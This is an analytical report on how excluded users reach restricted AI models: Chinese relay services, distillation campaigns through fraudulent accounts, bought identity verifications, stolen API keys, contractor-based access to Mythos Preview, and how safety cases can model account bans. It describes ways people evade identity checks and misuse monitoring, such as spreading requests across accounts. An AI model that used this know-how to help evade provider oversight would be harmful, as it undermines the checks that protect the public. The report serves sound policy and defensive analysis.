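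Randomized evidence shows that an enforcer whom firms take seriously also helps. Telling firms about the FATF standard did not make them significantly less likely to offer an untraceable company, even when the email mentioned that FATF might punish them. But when emails to US firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure, the share of approaches that led to an offer without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. US firms had good reason to fear the tax authority and had probably never dealt with FATF. An AI company that sells access through other businesses should likewise expect contracts requiring customer checks to have little effect if nobody inspects those checks.

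The results from banks suggest that companies should not rely on staff to notice suspicious customers. It is easier to apply one strict procedure to everybody who wants a dangerous product, and lighter checks to everybody else. The new DNA standards mostly work this way, since ordering a dangerous sequence triggers extra scrutiny however respectable the customer looks. The strict procedure must also establish who will really use the product, and get confirmation from somebody other than the applicant, such as a biosafety officer whose contact details the supplier found independently.

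Finally, the rule has to cover the customer's other options. Phone vendors can sell numbers from whichever country is cheapest, shell-company buyers can keep writing to agents until one says yes, and DNA suppliers fear losing orders to rivals that ask fewer questions. A single company can't make its competitors check their customers. According to Esvelt, the DNA industry's main trade group has asked Congress to regulate the industry because its members don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised buyers and have nobody to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

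## How have excluded users reached AI models anyway?

People excluded by an AI provider can look for a seller who doesn't check who they are, as buyers of untraceable shell companies did. The best-documented example is mainland China, where Anthropic has never offered Claude and OpenAI doesn't offer its API. People there use both companies' models anyway. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the buyers, as well as the AI laboratories that American officials worry about. Most of them never face an identity check, because they pay for access through somebody else's account.

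### How a relay hides its customers

A relay sends many people's requests through accounts its operator holds. Customers pay the operator, usually in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and receive a key that works only on the relay. The provider sees the account and the relay's location, but not who sent each request.

If the provider closes the account, the operator loses any credit left on it. The customer's next request goes through another account, and the customer may not notice. Qian describes a supply chain in which separate businesses register accounts, provide phone numbers, run relays and sell to the public, and few handle more than one or two of these steps. Shutting down one relay leaves its suppliers and customers in place, and Qian thinks a replacement can be running within hours.

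Qian argues that relays undermine monitoring as well as identity checks and bans. They probably harm monitoring the least, because the text of every request still has to reach the provider, whose filters can refuse it whoever sent it. But the provider can no longer tell which requests come from the same person. So someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions is harder to spot if a relay spreads them across 50 accounts.

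Relays also have legitimate uses. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies run them to store repeated AI queries and reduce their bills. A provider that blocked every server forwarding requests for several people would therefore block these companies too.

### How many relays are there?

Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that the security firm Team Cymru found 10,867 relay servers in eight days of internet scanning data, and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 different networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so an AI provider would need many hosting companies to cooperate to shut most of them down. The later increase may reflect longer searching as much as new relays.

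Team Cymru also measured traffic at 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to these relays and downloaded more than 7. That averages about 13 addresses per relay, although a whole office can share one address. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4.

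The researchers could not read the requests or the answers. They thought the large uploads to Anthropic could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't confirm distillation or any other abuse. Ordinary programming could produce the same pattern, because coding assistants often resend files and earlier conversation with each new request. The measurements show that there is a great deal of hidden access, but not how many people use it or how much of it is harmful.

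The relay business has its own suppliers. Most of the relays ran one of two free programs by the same developer, and the newer program's page listed 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sold access to models through relays, seven sold connections that appear to come from ordinary homes, and two sold AI accounts. The software also lets operators audit customers' prompts, which they could do to turn away customers who might get an account banned or to collect the prompts for sale.

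### Why excluded users can pay less than permitted ones

Relays usually charge about 1 yuan, or 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. A programmer in Shanghai whom Anthropic excludes may therefore pay much less for Claude than an intended customer in Chicago.

Flat-rate subscriptions make some of this access possible. Suppose a $200 monthly plan allows as much use as $2,000 would buy through the API. An operator who splits the plan among 20 people and charges each $15 makes a $100 profit, while each customer gets $100 worth of use at an 85% discount. In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an investigation by China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), one operator said that his software had shared a single account among dozens of people in a day.

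Operators also resell free trial credit, unused allowances and discounts meant for students or companies. Willison (2026) adds stolen credit cards, disputed card payments and poorly protected customer-support chatbots to the list. In these cases the provider or a theft victim pays for the discount. The operator who shared his account among dozens of people thought anyone with costs below a tenth of the official price was almost certainly getting access illegitimately.

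Some operators may earn more from their customers' conversations than from selling access. A relay can store every prompt and answer, and records of real programming work are valuable for training models. Chinese developers told Qian that operators offered cheap access mainly to attract customers whose records they could sell, but Qian could not verify how systematically they sold the records.

Anthropic later found evidence of such sales. According to its *Countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude conversations bought from data vendors, who had obtained them through intermediaries. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, ran its own relay through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the relay to collect training data. If so, the regional ban has had the side effect of sending ordinary users to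 services that may pass their conversations to the competitors Anthropic most wants to exclude.

Starting a relay takes little money or skill. One estimate in China Newsweek's investigation put the initial cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (about $280 to $700). A factory worker who followed tutorials and used AI to build a site was soon taking in 1,000 to more than 10,000 yuan a day in customer deposits.

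### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

Relay customers can't see which model answers them, so an operator can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, identified 17 relay services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The study tested three of these services in depth, comparing their versions of eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with the official ones, but did not test Claude.

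To identify the model behind each service, Zhang and colleagues sent the service a set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model, and in three more they differed substantially from the official version's. The method wrongly flagged genuine models in 3% of controlled trials, so about one false alarm would be expected among the 24 cases. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of a small open-weight Chinese model.

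Other customers apparently got the model they had paid for. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's stronger models at the time, passed the identity test at all three services. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was also identified correctly, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. A relay can therefore supply much worse answers even when the identity test detects no substitution.

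These results mean that counting relay customers overstates how many excluded users reach a capable model. But substitution probably offers the least protection against the users a provider worries about most. A laboratory spending heavily on distillation can test what it is buying and change supplier, while a student may never notice the substitute.

Relays can put customers' security at risk as well as give them worse answers. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and her colleagues tested more than 400 relays, China Newsweek reported. Nine inserted malicious code into their responses, and one broke into a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet.

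### What 670 exchanges per account means for detection

MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

A busy programmer could easily exceed that average in a month, so a simple limit on each account's use would either miss most of the fraudulent accounts or block many legitimate customers. Use per account varied widely, though. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

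Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Other campaigns sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. One such prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would look harmless if it appeared only once.

Stricter identity checks at sign-up might make the accounts harder to obtain, but they wouldn't reveal these patterns. Relays can obscure the patterns by mixing a laboratory's requests with those of unrelated customers.

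The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in September varied even more. The table uses its figures to calculate how heavily the laboratories used each account.

| Campaign | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in one day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
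| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

At its peak, the average Alibaba account handled more exchanges in a day than the average account from the February disclosure handled in total. Alibaba apparently got so much from each account that it could use them conspicuously and accept losing them. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Moonshot's accounts, by contrast, would have looked like those of light users, at six exchanges a day.

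Moonshot's figures also show that people can reach Claude without trying to evade its restrictions. Moonshot was passing some customers' requests to Claude while telling them that its own Kimi model was answering. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude in the same way. These customers had never tried to pass Anthropic's gate, so stricter questions at sign-up could not have kept them out.

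Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, more than nine times the total it had disclosed for three laboratories in February. Copying may not have increased ninefold, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at finding it. But the measures Anthropic announced in February did not prevent copying on a far larger scale than it had reported then. All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses, and outsiders don't have the account records needed to check them.

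### What happened after each tightening?

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 was meant to stop Chinese companies from using Claude through foreign subsidiaries. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance were still reaching Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

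In April 2026, Anthropic began checking some users' documents and selfies. By late June, sellers on Telegram were offering accounts that they said had already passed these checks, according to 钛媒体's *Claude封号简史*, which cites a WIRED investigation.

新智元's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), based partly on Financial Times reporting, describes how Anthropic's next crackdown went beyond identity to target relays, foreign subsidiaries, access through cloud companies and personal accounts that employers paid for. Many users, including people on team plans, lost their accounts without warning in late June and early July. According to the article, large companies seldom use relays because they don't want to expose their code and business plans. They were therefore more vulnerable to the measures against subsidiaries and cloud access than to those against relays.

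Anthropic's search for users in restricted regions also damaged trust in the company. A security researcher found that Claude Code, its programming tool, contained hidden code that marked some requests likely to come from those regions. An Anthropic employee acknowledged this, called it an experiment from March and said the company was removing it. The Chinese government then told people to delete Claude Code over an alleged backdoor, and Anthropic replied that it had never permitted them to use it, according to CNN Indonesia's *China Minta Pengguna Hapus AI Claude Code, Ini Jawaban Anthropic* (2026).

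In September, 雷峰网's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* reported that the bans had reached staff of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft in China. One account registered in Singapore was reportedly caught because it had been active on a Sunday that was a working day in China. This suggests that behaviour can reveal a user's location even when the account's registration details conceal it.

In October Anthropic published an article describing a new system for detecting distillation. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. Within four hours of publication, a Chinese AI blogger pointed out that the article also showed ordinary users how to avoid bans.

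By November there were reports of sellers paying people to take the identity check. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, describes a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote by someone who claimed to have travelled from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to verify Claude accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that any of these deals succeeded, but the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians at 350 to 2,400 yuan, depending on the subscription. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports a similar trade in Russia using documents of citizens of other former Soviet countries, but its source is a Telegram channel.

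The identity check seems to have made evasion harder. Members of Chinese forums complained about the quality of AI-generated documents, which may be why some sellers looked for real people instead. Recruiting a villager takes more time and money than renting a phone number for a few cents.

A verified account costs roughly $50 to $340, which could deter someone who wants one for personal use. A relay can split that cost among its customers. If 30 people share a $50 account, each pays less than $2, and the seller's price may already include a subscription. The check therefore costs a lone user much more than a relay customer, unless Anthropic closes shared accounts before the operator can recover the money.

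The villagers could also suffer if these reports are accurate. Qian warns that traders can resell people's faces and documents for use in opening fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the people they recruited with the legal consequences.

### Has access become dearer, scarcer or less reliable?

There is little sign that the identity checks made relays more expensive. Qian, writing after the checks began, put typical prices at 10% to 30% of the official rate. In June, China Newsweek found advertisements at 7% and heard of prices as low as 3%. Relays this cheap may not have supplied the real model, and nobody appears to have published consistent price data for the months since. Tang Ke, a relay operator, expected an officially licensed replacement for his relay to cost more than the cheapest relays but be more dependable.

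Resold access also appears easy to find. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported in October that one occupant of a Beijing office building estimated that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reported that resellers were still advertising openly in late November.

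There is better evidence that access has become less reliable. Four of the 17 services in the CISPA study had closed by the time the team finished its paper. The identity company Okta warns in *Free tokens for sale* that providers' controls can suddenly cut off customers and disrupt complex work. A hobbyist may tolerate this, but a company would take a considerable risk by building a product on a service that could close without warning.

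People with their own accounts have had similar trouble. One paying customer in China lost a replacement account a minute after subscribing, though Anthropic refunded the payment and later restored the original account. Another had used Claude for over a year and worried about being identified as Chinese, but Anthropic closed the account because its system flagged the user as under 18. Some Chinese users also complain that Anthropic banned them after they completed the identity check.

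Chinese enforcement has also disrupted the relays, and may have closed some that would have survived Anthropic's bans. In 2026, police in Shanghai detained a relay operator for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, and other operators shut down when they heard about it. In June, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about relays that leaked data or installed malicious code, and at least one wholesale supplier began requiring resellers to hold a Chinese internet licence.

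Controls on what a model will do have had some success even where access gates failed. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after Fable's safeguards hampered the effort. It then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker.

Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it supplies only to chosen organisations. Relays may have had no Mythos accounts to pool, since thousands of invented customers would be hard to hide on a short list of known ones. Laboratories may also have found the public models good enough, or have made attempts that Anthropic didn't detect.

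## Does limiting a model to developers or chosen organisations keep others out?

Anthropic could keep its list of Mythos customers short because it wanted only a few dozen. Companies offer many other models to anyone who counts as a developer, which in practice means selling them through a programming interface (API) instead of a consumer app. "Developer-only" therefore describes how a model is sold. Developers often use an API to build products for other people, so a provider with 10,000 developer customers could easily have millions of users, most of whom have never seen its terms.

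### From the end user to the provider

A 15-year-old might type a chemistry question into a study app. The app's developer adds some instructions and sends the question to a gateway, a business that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. The gateway forwards it to the model provider, perhaps through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, and the answer comes back along the same path. The student has not shown a passport, though someone else on that path may have.

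| Business | Its own customer | What it usually knows about the student |
|---|---|---|
| App developer | The student | A login and the conversation; her age only if it asks or checks |
| Gateway or reseller | The developer | The text of the question, and an identifier if the developer supplies one |
| Cloud platform | Whoever holds the cloud account | The same, if the gateway passes the identifier on |
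| Model provider | The platform, the gateway, or a developer who connects directly | The same, if the identifier gets that far |

The student has done nothing wrong in this example, and the developer may not have either. Under the heading "Know your customer", OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends much milder checks than a bank would. It says that users should generally have to register and log in, that linking to an existing Gmail or Facebook login may help, and that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. It also explains how to handle users who haven't logged in. A developer can therefore pass OpenAI's organisation check and then offer the model to anonymous visitors.

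The student also misses some of the protections in the provider's own app. OpenAI runs age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, so a teenager who reaches the same model through another company's product depends on whatever safeguards that company has built.

How much she can do with the model depends on the app. A shop's support bot that only takes questions from a drop-down list gives her almost nothing beyond the shop's answers, and OpenAI recommends narrow inputs and outputs partly for that reason. An app with an open text box may give her nearly everything the model can do, though the model's own refusals still apply. Lawful products therefore leave a large gap in a rule meant to exclude minors or people in unsupported countries. They are less useful to someone who wants a model with reduced safeguards, because OpenAI doesn't let customers build public products on that kind of access.

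### Identifiers for users the provider never meets

Providers can recover some of the missing information by asking developers to label each request with a code for the person who sent it. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier and asks developers to create it by hashing the person's username or email address, which produces a string that is the same each time but doesn't name them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same practice for requests that go through Vercel's gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

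An identifier for each end user lets a provider cut off one user instead of a whole business. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity on its more dangerous models passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire organisation when the developer hasn't supplied identifiers. If the developer has supplied them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI only recommends identifiers, but this rule gives an app with 50,000 paying customers a strong reason to send them.

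OpenRouter, a gateway that resells access to many companies' models, tells developers that requests without a user code reach the provider under a single account-level identity, so one person's misuse can get everyone on the account blocked. When a developer supplies a code and the provider requires one, OpenRouter uses the code to create its own hashed identity and never forwards the original.

None of this shows the provider how old anyone is or where they live. A blocked person can also come back if the app lets them open a second account. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI advises developers to send a code for the session, which might last no longer than the visit. OpenAI can completely block an identifier from its models and currently can't reverse the block, but it tells developers they need their own controls to make the block effective.

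The bigger weakness is that the developer assigns the codes. If the developer is honest, they let the provider separate one bad user from thousands of good ones. But a relay operator has no reason to assign them truthfully, and the provider can't easily tell whether two codes belong to two people. A safety identifier is therefore a form of attestation by the developer about its users, and it helps mainly when the provider has vetted the developer.

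### Stolen and leaked keys

An API key is a long password that a developer's software sends with every request. Anyone who has the key can use the developer's account at the developer's expense. A thief can therefore get access without going through the checks that the developer passed.

Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 is the best-documented example. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI Service, a cloud version of OpenAI's models, to produce illicit content. They had scraped the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a website the network depended on.

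Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and describes how the network divided its work. Some members wrote the tools, and others adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels. Customers then used the tools to make images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. A stolen key alone would not have been enough, since Azure's safeguards also applied to the key's rightful owner. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* notes that Microsoft alleges both the use of stolen keys and technical measures to get around its controls.

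Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many people used the stolen access. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers a tip that one proxy had more than 3,500 users, but some of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members of the network who were blaming each other.

Microsoft considers the lawsuit a powerful deterrent and cites the infighting as evidence. Suing also went further than suspending accounts, which Henderson and Lemley found to be the norm among model makers. But Microsoft had to identify people in several countries and took about seven months after the discovery to name the defendants, which a provider could hardly do for every stolen key.

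There are many keys to steal. GitGuardian looks for passwords and keys that programmers have accidentally published in their code, and its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, about 3,500 a day and 81% more than in 2024. It found that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, was much more likely to miss keys from newer AI vendors when screening code for secrets before publication.

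This is a count of leaks, and the number of thefts could be far lower. Some of the keys will have expired or had no credit, and many will be for services other than frontier models. GitGuardian also sells tools for managing leaked credentials, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Still, a thief needs only one working key, and owners can be very slow to cancel leaked ones. According to daily.dev's summary of the report, 64% of the valid secrets of all kinds that leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026. Many owners have presumably been warned, since GitGuardian automatically emails people when it sees them publish a secret, and it sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025.

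AI coding tools may be making this worse. Code changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for all public changes on GitHub. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the people who use it, and GitGuardian says human behaviour remains critical.

Vetting customers doesn't prevent them from leaking their API keys by accident. In July 2025, Krebs on Security reported that an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency had leaked an API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That employee would have passed an identity check. Accepting the key only from approved network addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, would help more.

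### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to around 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. A handful of people who had not been given access started using the model the same day.

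The public learned of this two weeks later from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cited an unnamed person and documentation its reporters had seen. The users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reached Mythos through a contractor's environment. They had used it regularly since launch day and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

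Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear how long the access lasted.

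The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but there is much less evidence about what they did with it. The group reportedly described itself as curious. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed by The Decoder, the group avoided cyberattacks and tried the model on harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The same source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic could presumably check much of this in its logs, but outsiders have only the word of people close to the group.

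If the account is right, it was lucky that the people who got in did not have worse intentions, because one person who did might have done serious damage in two weeks. In Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an official says the model found these vulnerabilities when American agencies tested it on their own networks.

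Stricter selection of Glasswing partners would not have stopped the group, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A list of approved customers does not cover the contractors who test, host or otherwise work on a model before and after its release. They need some access to do their jobs, and their employers' security may be weaker than the developer's.

The list of approved organisations also understates how many people can reach a model. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*) that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". As with the researchers who received LLaMA, small individual risks add up. If 2,000 people each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in over a year,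 the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%.

Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is possible, but it doesn't follow, because the group included a contractor. A foreign intelligence service would first have to get a contractor of its own, and there is no public evidence that any did.

Outsiders can also gain access without trying. Holmes and Drew report in *New Security Breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI Proved Mark Zuckerberg Right* that, hours after Anthropic said it was investigating, OpenAI accidentally made several of its unreleased models available in its Codex coding app.

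### What small programmes do better

Small programmes still have advantages over an open developer platform, mostly because they have few accounts to watch. Suppose a monitoring system flags 0.5% of accounts each week for unusual behaviour. A programme with 50 customers gets about one flag a month, so staff can phone the customer to ask about it. A platform with a million accounts gets 5,000 flags a week and will have to handle most of them automatically.

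A provider can also write much tighter rules for a few organisations. OpenAI approves Daybreak customers for a particular workspace or API project, and keeps the extra permissions off until an administrator enables them. A customer that also runs a public app on OpenAI's models must keep that traffic separate. Customers may not share access with outsiders, so a stranger's request in a Daybreak project is both unusual and a breach of contract, whereas such requests are normal on an ordinary developer account.

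Providers can also cut off one organisation and leave another connected. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that when the US export order shut down other versions of Mythos in June, some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. The decision may have been bad for European defenders, but it shows that a provider can control access customer by customer when it knows who they all are. Anthropic could also end the Discord group's use of Mythos at any time, whereas Meta couldn't withdraw LLaMA once the weights were on 4chan.

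Strangers used Mythos regularly for two weeks, which suggests that these advantages depend on somebody using them. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the risks of giving access to a related group, the outside specialists who test models for developers. These risks include stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. The paper, which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, recommends giving each person the least access they need, for a limited time, and designing the system on the assumption that someone will break in. The same measures seem appropriate for a contractor's environment with access to Mythos.

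### When the provider keeps no records

Many businesses ask AI companies for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. A bank or hospital, for example, may have promised its customers that nobody else will store their information. But the provider then can't compare new requests with earlier ones.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. It also says harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. Someone could therefore split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and escape notice, even if they sent every request from one account without using a relay to scatter them.

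Third-party platforms also reduce what a developer can learn about its users. When OpenAI began offering its more permissive cyber model in April 2026, it warned that customers might face limits on using it with zero data retention, particularly through other companies' platforms. OpenAI said it may have "less direct visibility" there into who the user is, what environment they are working in and why they are asking. It now offers a later cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on Amazon Bedrock. Customers still need Daybreak Red access, so OpenAI isn't relying on Amazon's sign-up process alone, but how much it can observe afterwards presumably depends on what Amazon shares.

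Anthropic responded to the same problem by keeping data for 30 days, starting with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company had seen thieves use enterprise customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Requests made with a stolen key come from an approved account, so a change in the account's behaviour may be the only sign of theft. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule hard to accept.

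Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to monitor data that their staff can't read. Under Anthropic's new system, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Software scans a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, then sends any alerts to the customer, whose employees investigate. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also alerts the customer, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of the problem, which it can use to decide whether to act. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must have Private Safety Processing set up.

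Anthropic planned to phase in its system from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, temporarily giving up some of the records it had said it needed.

Alerting the customer should work well when somebody has stolen a key, because the owner wants to know and can cancel it. Alerts should also help an employer catch staff who misuse an account. They would work badly with a front company that had passed vetting, because they would go to the people responsible for the misuse.

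## How far can a safety case rely on an access gate?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A developer who includes an access gate in one has to say what the gate achieves, which is harder than saying what it checks. For example, "We verify customers' passports" describes a procedure, but a reviewer needs to know how many malicious people the procedure stops or how much it slows them down, and whether that is enough given how dangerous the model is.

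### What could a developer claim?

The strongest claim is that unintended users can't get in. To support it, a developer would need a leakage rate close to zero among determined people, whether they use a false identity, a borrowed account, a stolen key or a contractor's login. Tests can't prove that the rate is exactly zero. If 60 test attempts all fail, the true rate could still be about 5%, because a gate with that rate would stop all 60 about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%). About 300 failed attempts in a row would be needed to rule out rates above 1% with similar confidence.

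Even a gate that lets in only 1% of malicious people may be too weak, since if 100 of them tried independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got in. Self-attestation can't come close to supporting a claim that the rate is this low, and the trade in verified accounts suggests that document-and-selfie checks can't either. Limiting access to a short list of known customers has a better chance, although unauthorized people were using Mythos Preview, which was limited in this way, on the day Anthropic announced it.

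A developer could instead accept that some unintended users will get in, and claim that doing so takes more money and time than access is worth to them. The developer would need evidence of the price of an account, how long it takes to get one, how many accounts a person needs, and how much money and time that person is willing to spend. The last of these is the hardest to measure, and it depends on the alternatives. If a free model is nearly as good, a small obstacle may be enough to send a malicious user elsewhere, but then the gate has prevented very little harm.

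The third possible claim is that the developer can identify unintended users and remove them after they gain access. To do this, the developer must detect them before they get what they want from the model, trace the account to the right person, and keep that person out after a ban. The developer could measure these abilities by recording how long test accounts stay open, how often the name on file belongs to the person typing, and how quickly someone returns after a ban. Self-attestation contributes little here beyond grounds for closing an account.

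### The ban evaluation

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a gate could contribute to a numerical estimate of risk. The paper describes a hypothetical developer, so it contains a design for the tests but no results. The developer wants to show that its AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above some threshold. It already knows the assistant could be dangerous without safeguards, so it can't argue that the model is too weak to do much harm.

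The calculation covers novices, whom the paper defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. The developer relies on expert judgement to claim that the assistant wouldn't push risk over the threshold by helping anyone else.

The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and bans users who keep making suspicious requests. KYC is meant only to make it difficult and risky for a banned novice to open another account. Clymer and colleagues don't expect it to identify a malicious novice at the first sign-up. Their case therefore depends mostly on making access difficult and risky, rather than on keeping everyone out.

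To measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, the developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. It then pays a group of testers, called a red team, to try to get the assistant to fulfil them. When testers would have lost an account in this "main evaluation", the developer tells them and adds a time penalty to their score instead of banning them. If testers had to keep replacing accounts, they would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would be more erratic.

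The developer uses a separate "ban evaluation" to decide how many hours each ban should add as a penalty. In this evaluation, a second red team looks for ways past the KYC check. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. Otherwise, the test could make the gate look far stronger than it is, because criminals may have quicker ways past it.

The developer then puts the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Expected harm per year is

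R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the uplift.

Safeguards enter the calculation by delaying success. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests per unit of time, so that *r* requests would take *r/Q* without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes a further *E(r)*. The model assumes that

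p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

A novice who persists has the same chance of success as before but has to work longer. Risk falls because the extra work leads some people to give up.

The table shows this with invented numbers. Twenty people start an attempt each year, and anyone who finishes the necessary work has a 10% chance of success. A person using the safeguarded assistant needs 40 extra accounts because of bans. The example ignores the time spent getting past refusals and assumes a 40-hour week.

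| Situation | Work needed | People willing to do that much | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 weeks | 1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 weeks | 10 | 1.0 |
| Bans, and a new account takes six hours | 16 weeks | 6 | 0.6 |
| Bans, and a new account takes ten minutes | About 10.2 weeks | Almost 10 | Almost 1.0 |

Bans reduce the uplift from 0.9 successes a year to 0.5 if getting an account takes six hours, but hardly reduce it if a seller can supply one in ten minutes. The provider's rules and classifiers could be identical in both cases.

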